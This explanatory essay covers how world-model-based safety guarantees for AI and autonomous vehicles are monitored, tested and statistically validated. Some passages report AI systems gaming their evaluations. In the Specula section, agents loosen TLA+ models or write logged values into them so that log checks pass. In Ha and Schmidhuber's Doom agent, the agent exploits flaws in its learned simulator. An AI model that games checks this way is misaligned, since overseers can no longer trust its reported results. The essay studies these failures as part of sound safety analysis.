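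That delay affects the safety guarantee. In a later paper, the two researchers proved that a fallback keeps the system safe after a bad command, because it replaces the command in time. After a physical deviation, their theorem requires the fallback to act from the start of the interval in which the deviation occurred. The monitor detects the deviation only at the end of that interval, so the safety margin has to cover any damage done in between.

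### Noisy and partial measurements

Real sensors are inexact, and some quantities have no sensor. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, therefore weaken the check. Two consecutive readings pass if the model allows a transition between some pair of possible true values close enough to those readings. If an actuator is imprecise, the monitor checks whether some disturbance within the allowed range would explain the measured effect.

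The safety guarantee depends on the assumptions that sensor errors never exceed a known limit Δ and that the controller is safe for *every* true value compatible with its readings. With the speedometer error of 0.5 m/s from the earlier example, the vehicle may need 45.3 m to stop when the speedometer reads 20 m/s, so reacting at 45 m is too late even on a dry road.

Comparing only the last two readings can also miss a slow drift. In the paper's example, one aircraft measures another's constant speed of 0.5 with an error of up to 0.1. Two correct readings can differ by 0.2, so the monitor has to accept any change up to that size. The measured speed can therefore drift from its true value over several steps, and the monitor raises the alarm only when a single step exceeds 0.2. In general, the check tolerates a total drift of 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps. The monitor can catch such drift by carrying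 forward the range of true values consistent with all readings so far, which narrows as more readings arrive.

The wet road causes this kind of slow deviation. In every 0.1 s of braking, the vehicle slows by 0.1 m/s less than the model requires, which is far too little to distinguish from speedometer errors of up to 0.5 m/s. A monitor that compares only successive readings will probably raise no alarm during the stop. One that uses the full history raises the alarm after about 1 s of braking if the readings are exact, and after about 2 s in the worst case.

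Mitsch and Platzer simulated their monitors with randomly chosen sensor errors. Of the steps that the water-tank monitor passed, 6% did not actually fit the model, and the monitor raised a false alarm on 7% of the steps that did fit. For a model of train control, the figures were 0% and 2%. The 6% is a share of the passed steps, not of the faulty ones, so it isn't a miss rate. At the water-tank monitor's 7% rate, a run of 50 steps produces an average of up to 3.5 false alarms, each of which interrupts normal operation.

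### Betting that the data have changed

False alarms accumulate in any monitor that runs a separate statistical test at every step. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the monitor runs ten times a second, it raises 36 false alarms an hour on average. Conformal test martingales avoid this by limiting the probability of any false alarm over the whole run.

The monitor bets against the claim that all the data, old and new, are exchangeable, which roughly means that the new data resemble the old. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) explains a simple version. Each observation gets a score, such as the measured stopping distance minus the predicted one. The monitor then computes p, roughly the share of all scores so far that are lower than the new one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the values of p are independent and spread evenly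 between 0 and 1.

The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each observation by

1 + b(p − 0.5),

where b is 1 to bet on high values of p, −1 to bet on low ones and 0 to sit out. Since p averages 0.5 under exchangeability, the average multiplier is 1 and the game is fair. The simple version splits the capital equally between the three bets and moves a little of it between them after every step, so that it can follow a change in either direction. If stops become longer than they used to be, p is usually high and the capital bet on high values grows exponentially.

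If the alarm is set to go off when the capital reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the run. This is because a gambler can't expect to profit from a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and quits on reaching 100 has an average final capital of at most 1, so the probability of reaching 100 is at most 1%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general result, Ville's inequality, which also holds for games that are unfair to the gambler. *Betting on Moments* (2026) adds that the evidence is valid at any stopping time, so engineers can check the capital after every observation without weakening the guarantee. The difficult part is choosing bets that make the capital grow quickly after a real change.

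Vovk and colleagues measured detection delays on a wine data set. They trained several algorithms on white wines, monitored another 1,000 white wines, and then switched to 1,000 red ones. The table shows how many red wines were monitored before the alarm at 100, over 1,000 repetitions.

| Score | Median delay | Middle half of repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training example | 29 | 26 to 32 |
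| Signed prediction error of a neural network | 55 | 44 to 72 |
| Signed prediction error of a support vector machine | 156 | 100 to 294 |
| Absolute prediction error of a support vector machine | 720 | 300 to no alarm |

The score with the shortest delay does not use the predictions. It detects unusual inputs, so it would have raised the alarm even if the algorithm had predicted red wines perfectly. The other scores detect a change in the errors, which an engineer needs to know about before retraining a model. Dropping the sign of the error made detection slower, because the monitor could no longer detect that the errors had shifted in one direction.

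These delays are too long for an emergency. The capital can grow by at most half with each observation, and at first only a third of it is on the right bet. With one score per stop, the capital takes 15 stops to grow from 1 to 100, even if every wet stop is longer than all earlier ones. Scoring the deceleration every 0.1 s would provide 15 observations in 1.5 s, but readings from the same stop resemble one another, so they aren't exchangeable with readings from other stops and the 1% limit on false alarms no longer applies. The method is better suited to gradual changes, such as brake pads wearing down across a fleet.

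The capital also shrinks while nothing changes, so after a long quiet period it has to recover before the monitor can raise an alarm. A variant called CUSUM corrects for this by comparing the capital with its lowest earlier value. Its guarantee is weaker. With an alarm at 10,000-fold growth, the first false alarm comes after at least 10,000 observations on average, but one will probably come eventually. If a detector is slow to respond to a change, the new data also join the comparison and begin to look normal. In some of the wine experiments, the capital stopped growing for this reason.

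Even a correct alarm shows only that the data have changed, and better tyres can trigger one as easily as worse brakes. If the model keeps learning during operation, its scores may also change because the model has changed, even if the road stays the same. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how useful the assumption of exchangeability is when the monitored learner produces the scores.

### When nobody can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

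Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise unfamiliar conditions before the model makes a mistake. The detector learns only from familiar data, since nobody has examples of every condition that might arise. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked when this can work. For a detector that only separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, the error they consider amounts to

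(1 − α) × (share of familiar inputs rejected) + α × (share of unfamiliar inputs accepted),

where α is the proportion of unfamiliar inputs during use. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error, given enough familiar data, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

They proved that this is impossible if every pair is under consideration, because of overlap. Suppose 30% of dry roads have dark asphalt, and all wet roads look just like it to the camera. A detector that rejects dark roads stops the vehicle on 30% of dry roads, and one that accepts them misses every wet road. Rejecting dark roads gives the lower error if more than 23% of roads are wet, and accepting them does if fewer are. Images of dry roads don't show how many roads are wet or what wet roads look like.

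Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. A finite sample leaves gaps between the familiar examples, and the data don't show whether an input in a gap is familiar. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited complexity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the proof to detectors of any complexity, but also identifies assumptions that make detection learnable.

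| What engineers know in advance | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | Not in general |
| A gap of at least a known size separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the probability density of one group changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a region without dents or holes | Not in general, with two or more variables |

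If the gap is at least τ, the detector can accept every input within τ of a familiar example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. Engineers can work out in advance how many examples they need if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size, as they do when the operational design domain sets a range for every variable. That number can be enormous, for the same reason that a grid of tests becomes too large to run with ten variables.

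Engineers can still detect a particular danger that they know about. A rain sensor works because somebody knew that water matters and chose a measurement that differs between wet and dry roads. The theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of novelty without such knowledge. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar results for another common measure, how reliably a detector ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal algorithm and that different situations need different ones.

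### Detecting the problem in time

An alarm prevents an accident only if enough time remains for the fallback to work. On the wet road, the vehicle begins to brake 35 m from the obstacle but needs 40 m to stop, so the crash is already unavoidable. Even a perfect monitor that notices the weak braking 0.1 s later can't prevent it. The vehicle would have had to react 50 m from the obstacle, a quarter of a second earlier than it did.

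The fallback doesn't help either, because an emergency stop uses the same brakes on the same road. A fallback that depends on the assumption that has just failed provides little protection, even if it has its own proof. The tank had more margin, since its controller could drain up to 1 litre per second against a disturbance of 0.05. For the vehicle, engineers would also have to verify the fallback for wet roads and make the vehicle react earlier.

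They could also give the monitor something to measure before the emergency. If the vehicle learns that the road is wet, it can slow to 18.8 m/s, its speed limit for wet roads. It may need 0.5 s to respond and then 0.6 s to slow down at a comfortable 2 m/s², so the warning has to come at least 1.1 s, or about 22 m, before the vehicle is 45 m from an obstacle. Gentle braking won't reveal that the road is wet, because even a wet road allows 2 m/s². The vehicle needs a sensor for water or tyre grip, or an occasional hard test of its brakes, which would be unwelcome in traffic.

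An early warning usually relies on weaker evidence than a measured failure, so it produces more false alarms. A false rain warning slows the vehicle by 1.2 m/s, whereas a false emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash. A two-stage design therefore makes sense. A sensitive detector of unusual conditions makes the vehicle more cautious, and a strict check of the model's predictions can stop it.

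### Does a real guarantee need a monitor?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but objects that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee, because a proof that ensured safety would leave nothing for the monitor to detect.

A proof about a world model guarantees safety only in runs that follow the model, and the monitor checks whether the current run does. The theorem in ModelPlex needs both the proof and the monitor. Without the monitor, the current run provides no evidence for the theorem's assumption that the run follows the model. Conformance tests before deployment can also support that assumption, but their statistical guarantee applies only to runs like those in the tests.

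The objection does count against anyone who presents monitoring as a cure for an unreliable model. A monitor also assumes that sensor errors are bounded, that the system can't deviate too far between checks, and that the fallback still works when the model doesn't. On the wet road, the last assumption is false. These assumptions need evidence as much as the original model did, though they can be much easier to defend. For example, the claim that a vehicle's speed will stay within 0.1 m/s of the prediction over the next 0.1 s is far more modest than the claim that every road it ever meets will allow 6 m/s².

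Dalrymple and colleagues similarly propose relying less on the model by approving an AI system only for a limited period. The system then shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This works well if stopping is safe, as it is for a vehicle that can pull over. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so even its safe mode has to rely on a model of how it flies.

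## AI systems that exploit a model's errors, and models written by AI

A monitor detects a wrong prediction only after the vehicle has begun to act on it. Wrong predictions also become more common when an AI system uses the model to choose its actions. The system searches for plans that score well in the model, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. A model that fits all past data can therefore still be wrong about the plans the system chooses.

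### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose an AI system compares 1,000 ways to brake for an obstacle, each of which would in reality take the vehicle 1 m too far. The model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.5 m. A plan looks safe only if the model underestimates the distance travelled by more than 2σ (1 m), so the model wrongly approves 2.3% of plans picked at random.

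But the AI system picks the plan with the best prediction. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal error is below z, and φ(z) its density. The largest of n errors is below z only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(z)ⁿ. The average of the largest error is therefore

∫ z · nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz.

For n = 1,000 this comes to 3.24, so the chosen plan looks 3.24σ, or 1.6 m, better than it is. On average, the model predicts that the vehicle will stop 0.6 m short of the obstacle, but the vehicle hits it. The chance that all 1,000 plans look unsafe is about one in ten billion. Searching more plans increases the overrating slowly, from 1.5σ for ten plans to 4.9σ for a million.

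Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by estimated value. The overrating is largest when the options are equally good and shrinks as their true values move further apart. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. The overrating also shrinks if similar plans share the same errors, because the search then has fewer independent chances to find a large error.

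*The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each score towards the average. If the true values have mean m and standard deviation s, the corrected score is

m + (s²/(s² + σ²)) · (score − m).

For the 1,000 braking plans, s is zero and m is −1 metre, so every plan correctly gets a score of −1 metre. The correction works on average if the analyst has the right values of s, m and σ.

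The size of the error is hard to know, because a model's errors are usually largest where it has the least data. If 990 of the plans are familiar, with σ = 0.5 m, and ten are unfamiliar, with σ = 3 m, one of the unfamiliar plans gets the best score about 97% of the time. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* gives the example of a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, because the training data don't include the forklifts that drive there.

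A plan can also break a correlation the model relies on. Drivers slow down in the rain, so recordings of ordinary traffic may show shorter stopping distances on wet roads than on dry ones. A model that predicts stopping distance from the road surface alone could fit these recordings well, and a planner using it would prefer wet roads. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues more generally that safety assurance requires knowing what would happen if someone changed the conditions, which a model of correlations may get wrong.

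### Guarantees that survive a search

A sound overapproximation avoids this selection effect. If the real stopping distance is at most U(π) for every plan π, then it is at most U(π) for the plan the AI system picks, no matter how long the system searched. But the bound must hold for every plan available to the system, including plans that no engineer thought of.

A statistical guarantee over ordinary test runs offers no such protection. After 999 test stops, the chance that the next stop has a larger error than any before it is at most 0.1%, provided that all the stops are exchangeable. If the AI system then scores 1,000 plans whose errors are exchangeable with those in the tests, each of the 1,999 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the largest belongs to one of the plans is 1,000/1,999, or about 50%. An optimiser tends to pick that plan. Reducing the 50% to 0.1%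 would take 999,000 test stops.

It takes much less work to let the search finish and then test the chosen controller, without changing it, in new runs. The usual guarantee applies because those runs played no part in the choice. If the controller fails and the engineers use the optimiser to find another, they need new runs to test that one. A team that repeats this often enough will eventually find a bad controller that passes by luck.

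### An agent trained inside its own model

The best-known demonstration is Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), in which an agent had to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the game.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a controller that survived as long as possible inside this model, without playing the actual game. A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were.

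| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent scored almost the maximum inside the model but no better than random movement in the game. The high score at 0.10 did not require exploitation, because the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, and any controller would have scored well. In early experiments, however, the search found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. The controller could read the network's internal memory, which made these movements easier to find.

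Randomness made the tricks less reliable, and at a temperature of 1.15 the agent solved the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber found that 1.15 was best by testing the agent in that game. They could not have found this from the scores inside the model, which fall as the temperature rises.

The problem persists in larger models. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions their developers did not expect, and argue that the abilities of modern foundation models can make such failures worse.

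### Neural simulators and program code

Ha and Schmidhuber's model was a neural simulator, a network that learns to predict what happens next. An AI system can also write a world model as an ordinary program, which researchers call a code world model.

| | Neural simulator | Program code |
|---|---|---|
| What people can inspect | Weights without labels, from which researchers can recover some of what the network represents | The rules themselves, such as a line that sets braking to 6 m/s² |
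| What they can prove | Properties of small networks, or of a simpler abstraction whose error they must then bound | Properties of the rules, if the program is simple enough for a verifier |
| What they can test | Predictions against recordings, at every length of prediction | The same, and each branch of the program separately |
| Where it works best | Camera images and other things that are hard to describe in rules | Counts, positions, protocols and known equations |

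Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, compared programs written by a language model with a language model's direct predictions on three small simulated worlds, including a hospital triage queue. To produce each program, a language model received the world's rules in plain language. The system accepted the program if it ran without breaking declared invariants, conditions that must always hold. The accepted programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly, while a language model predicting each step directly completed none. The programs also correctly answered every question about values ten times outside the usual range, while a small network trained on 10,000 examples answered none correctly.

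These tests measure how well an AI system turns stated rules into code, not whether the rules match reality. Checking invariants is also a weak test. A braking program that assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s² and one that assumes 5 m/s² both satisfy "speed is never negative". Schwoebel and colleagues found that with a weaker language model, their check accepted every program, although none had all its branches right.

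### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Accurate predictions can hide serious errors in a neural model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks' preferred next turn was legal almost 100% of the time. But the street map the team reconstructed from one network's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

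In a simple game, for example, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. A network trained on random routes passed this test in only about half of cases, and networks trained on shortest routes passed in 10% or less. The team also forced detours by replacing some turns with random legal ones. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid journeys from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%.

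Changes in training have since helped. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. This produced a more coherent map, although all the networks compared scored 100% on predicting the next turn. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) improved results on the two-route test by training networks to predict several turns at once.

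In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the network trained on random routes and found a good map after all. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's internal state at least 90% of the times it was there. When they altered that state to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network chose the correct turn for the new location in 93% of 200 cases.

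They traced the mistakes to how the network uses the map. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over. This happened mostly late in a journey when the destination was still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of ordinary states and 5.4% of those in the harder test. Strengthening the position signal raised the success rate on journeys with detours from 63% to 72%.

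So Vafa and colleagues were wrong to infer from this network's routes that it lacked a faithful map. Their conclusion holds up better for the networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off fewer than a fifth of the intersections. Whether or not a network has a faithful map, a safety engineer still has to deal with routes that go wrong in unusual situations, which an optimiser may seek out. The diagnosis is still useful because it suggests that training the network on more long journeys could fix the routes.

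### AI-written models of real software

Software offers a cleaner test of AI-written models because engineers can log exactly what a program does. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write TLA⁺ models of eleven real systems. They scored each TLA⁺ model on whether its syntax was valid, whether it ran, whether it agreed with logs of the code (trace validation), and whether it satisfied properties the system should have.

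All four language models did well on a spinlock, a simple mechanism that lets one thread at a time use a resource. Etcd's version of the Raft protocol, with about 2,200 lines of code, was much harder. Only one of the four wrote a formal model good enough to compare with the logs, and it matched 8% of the logged actions. The figure was 15% with a tool that translated the code statement by statement.

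*Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, published on the website of SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, describes a later rerun with newer language models. The specifications they wrote had nearly perfect syntax but scored on average only about 46% for agreement with the logs and 41% for the required properties. The language models often reproduced a textbook protocol instead of modeling the code they were given. In ZooKeeper, for example, a server keeps only the latest vote from each of its peers. One AI-written model also kept the old votes, a common pattern in textbooks, and so reached states that the real software never enters.

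AI agents that can run tools and revise their work have since surpassed these results. *Specula*, the system that found 249 bugs, gets full marks for agreement and required properties on the current SysMoBench tasks, according to SIGOPS. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) also describes agents as able to saturate the benchmark, and finds that the instructions for writing a specification mattered more than the choice of language.

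These agents can exploit a test just as a planner exploits a model. *Specula* reports that when a model failed to match a log, agents tended to loosen the model's rules until the log passed, or to write the logged values into the model. In a model of Kudu, a data storage system, an agent let each new message overwrite the end of a server's list. The logs then passed, but the model allowed a delayed message to delete entries that the system had already committed.

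*Specula* counters this by also checking the model against required properties. This second check detects models that allow too much, while the comparison with logs detects those that allow too little. It caught the bad repair in the Kudu case. Agents write the properties too, so these can also be wrong. But *Specula* also tries to reproduce each suspected bug in the real code, and an agent can't make that succeed by editing the model.

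Even a full score covers only the behavior recorded in the logs. SIGOPS reports that in one run the logs contained no instances of a particular locking operation, so the test could not evaluate that part of the model.

Proving statements about such models is a separate skill. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can prove or refute statements about TLA⁺ specifications of real systems. The best agent, based on GPT-6.1 Sol, settled 44.3% of them within three attempts. A proof checker can confirm these results without logs, but the results don't show that the specification matches the code.

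### Success rates in learned simulators

Robot developers increasingly use neural simulators to evaluate policies, because real trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) measures a simulator's quality mainly by the correlation between policies' success rates in the simulator and in reality. Recent correlations are high.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies on real robots and in a simulator, with 90 matched sessions per policy, and reported a correlation of 0.983 between the two. But the simulator received each policy's sequence of actions, so the policies never had to react to its mistakes. *RoboWorld* (2026) let eight policies react to simulated images, and their ranking closely matched a leaderboard based on real robots. Agreement improved with more trials.

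A high correlation can hide a large error. If three policies succeed 50%, 60% and 70% of the time in reality and 70%, 80% and 90% in the simulator, the correlation is a perfect 1. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, but its scores can't support a claim that one of them fails at most 10% of the time. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations and slightly inflated scores in tests that used starting positions from the simulator's own training distribution. Both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks easier than they were in reality, although that comparison had only five real trials per policy and task.

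Two other studies measured the gap using a conventional simulator instead of real robots. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that its baseline often showed a robot completing a task after failing to grasp the object. Further training cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. In *PrimeSim* (2026), the average gap was 2.8 points over eight policies, and the ranking of the policies was exactly right. A competing simulator's success rates for the three strongest policies were 12 to 18 points too low, so the errors can go in either direction.

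These results provide little evidence about policies optimised to score well in the same simulator. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. This danger had already appeared in Singh's work with legged robots, where most controllers trained in more accurate copies of a simulator failed to walk.

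### Testing on data the AI has already seen

Data that an AI system saw before it wrote a model can refute the model but provide little evidence for it. A model that contradicts a reliable recording is wrong, whether or not the AI system had seen the recording. If the model agrees with a recording the system had seen, the system may have described the mechanism or merely reproduced the recording, and the agreement doesn't show which.

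Cheng and colleagues defend using open-source systems that are probably in the language models' training data, arguing that human engineers also study code before they model it. That is reasonable for the code, which is what the agent has to model. The logs used to test the model are different, because an agent that has read them can fit the model to them, as *Specula*'s agents did.

A calculation shows how much weaker the evidence becomes. Call a model bad if it fails on at least one run in 1,000. A bad model that someone fixed in advance passes n independent runs with probability at most 0.999ⁿ, so about 6,900 new runs reduce the chance of accepting it to 0.1%. If the AI system saw the runs first, it could have chosen any program that fits them. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, which is only about 125 characters of code, and the chance that some bad one among them passes is at most

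2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.999ⁿ.

Reducing this to 0.1% takes about 700,000 runs, a hundred times as many, and every further bit of program adds about 700 more. Seen data can therefore count as validation in principle if the model is very short and the data are plentiful, but a realistic simulator is far too long. A check that covers every case, such as a proof that two programs always give the same output, is an exception because it leaves no unchecked cases where an overfitted model could fail.

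In most cases engineers need runs recorded after the AI system has finished the model, or runs they can show it never had access to. The evaluator should be independent too. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that a simulator's value as evidence depends on its independence from the system under test, and an AI system that writes both a model and its tests may make the same mistake in each. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* says that an error in a learned environment can spread to every system that people train or certify in it, and asks whether anyone has independently tested the transfer to real conditions. For the braking vehicle, someone other than the model's author should choose the new stops and include the manoeuvres that the AI system now recommends.

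## What failure-free experience shows about rare failures

Suppose the braking vehicle completes 3,000 new stops without touching an obstacle. A vehicle that crashes once in 10,000 stops would pass this test 74% of the time, so the clean record doesn't show that the vehicle never crashes. But it does make high crash rates implausible, and engineers can calculate which ones.

### The zero-failure bound

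If the vehicle crashes with probability p on each stop and the stops are independent, the chance of n stops without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 stops without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on p, the probability of a crash per stop, is one in 1,000. A vehicle with a higher p would have had at most a 5% chance of such a record, but this doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the limit. One crash in n stops raises the limit from 3/n to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

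Halving the limit takes twice as many trials, which soon becomes impractical. For catastrophic failures in airliners, a common target is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Supporting that with a clean record takes three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years. The classic statements of this problem are two papers from 1993, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) summarises the argument that some systems need what engineers call ultra-high reliability, which no feasible amount of failure-free testing could demonstrate on its own.

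A clean record is also a weak basis for predicting the next period of use. If an assessor starts by treating every value of p as equally likely and then sees n trials without failure, the probability that the next m trials will also be free of failure is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After n hours without failure, the probability that a system will run for another n hours without failure is about one half. To be 99% confident that it will run for the next 1,000 hours without failure, the assessor needs to have seen about 99,000 hours without failure.

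### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

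By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its total three months earlier was just over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026). At that pace, it would have passed 275 million miles in July and would take less than a year and a half to drive that distance again, though the distance looked unattainable in 2016.

Even so, Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a perfect record would have fallen just short of significance. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. NBC Bay Area reported that nobody was blaming the Waymo. If every fatal crash counts, that death raises the required distance from 275 million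 to 435 million miles.

For more frequent events, Waymo's cars have already driven enough miles to compare them with human drivers. They had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas predicts 58. That difference is far too large to be chance.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it is below a limit. If the fleet's death rate equals that of human drivers, this takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or more than 40 years of driving at Waymo's 2026 pace.

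### Starting from what verification has shown

The zero-failure bound ignores everything engineers knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis can include that knowledge as a prior distribution over failure rates. But when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete one. Zhao and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference, which works in four steps:

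1. **State only the beliefs that evidence supports.** The assessor might be 90% confident, before any road tests, that a car meets its engineering goal of ε deaths per mile. Call this confidence θ.
2. **Consider every prior that agrees with those beliefs.** There are infinitely many, because the assessor hasn't said how the 90% is spread below ε or the 10% above it.
3. **Find the worst one.** This is the prior that leaves the least confidence, after the test, that the death rate is below the required limit p. For a test without deaths, it puts the whole of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. A car just above p is the hardest unacceptable car to expose, because it is the one most likely to finish the test without a death.
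4. **Update that prior with the test results.** After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

   θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and ε is a hundred times lower. Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε).

They calculated the results for 10% and 90%, and the other Bayesian results follow from the same method.

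| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| None that the assessor can defend | No distance is enough |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| Zero-failure bound, which uses no prior | 275 million |

If the assessor can't defend any prior confidence, the worst prior puts all its probability just above p, and no amount of driving can change that. Under this method, road tests can strengthen a case for safety only if the assessor already has some confidence from another source, such as formal verification of a simple backup system that brings the car to a stop. To estimate that confidence, Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. A proof based on a world model can also contribute to it, if the stated confidence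 allows for the possibility that the model is wrong.

The same method can reduce the number of test stops the braking vehicle needs. If verification justifies 90% confidence that it crashes at most once in 10,000 stops, 830 crash-free stops, rather than 3,000, are enough to support a limit of one crash in 1,000. However, no number of stops will support a limit below one in 10,000, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

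A single death raises the number of miles needed in the example from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The worst prior now assumes that a car that meets its goal is so safe that a death is almost impossible, so under that prior the death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet its goal. The assessor also has to state the lowest death rate that is physically possible, which limits how safe the prior can assume a car to be. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre can burst even on a car with perfect software. With 10⁻¹² instead, the total would be about 920 million miles. Road tests can't show which figure is right, so an assessor should report the result for several.

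### Stops that fail together

The zero-failure bound assumes independent trials. Suppose the braking vehicle makes its 3,000 stops over 30 days, 100 a day, and that it fails every stop on wet days and none on dry days. All the stops within a day then have the same outcome, so the team has only 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the share of failed stops is 9.5%, almost a hundred times the 0.1% that the formula gives for 3,000 independent stops.

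Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons why software failures cluster. One failure can corrupt the program's memory and cause the next. Operating conditions can also get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. Salako and Zhao add a second unknown to the analysis, the probability that a run fails if the previous one did, and let the assessor state how confident they are that runs are independent.

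Salako and Zhao found that a longer clean record can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. If a system fails on average once in 10,000 runs, and the runs are independent, it has only about a 0.005% chance of completing 100,000 runs without a failure. But a system that alternates between long good and bad periods could easily do so, even if it fails much more often overall. Once a record is better than the engineers' goal would predict, a long good period becomes the more likely explanation. They therefore advise assessors to check, before testing begins, that they have enough confidence in the system for good results to help.

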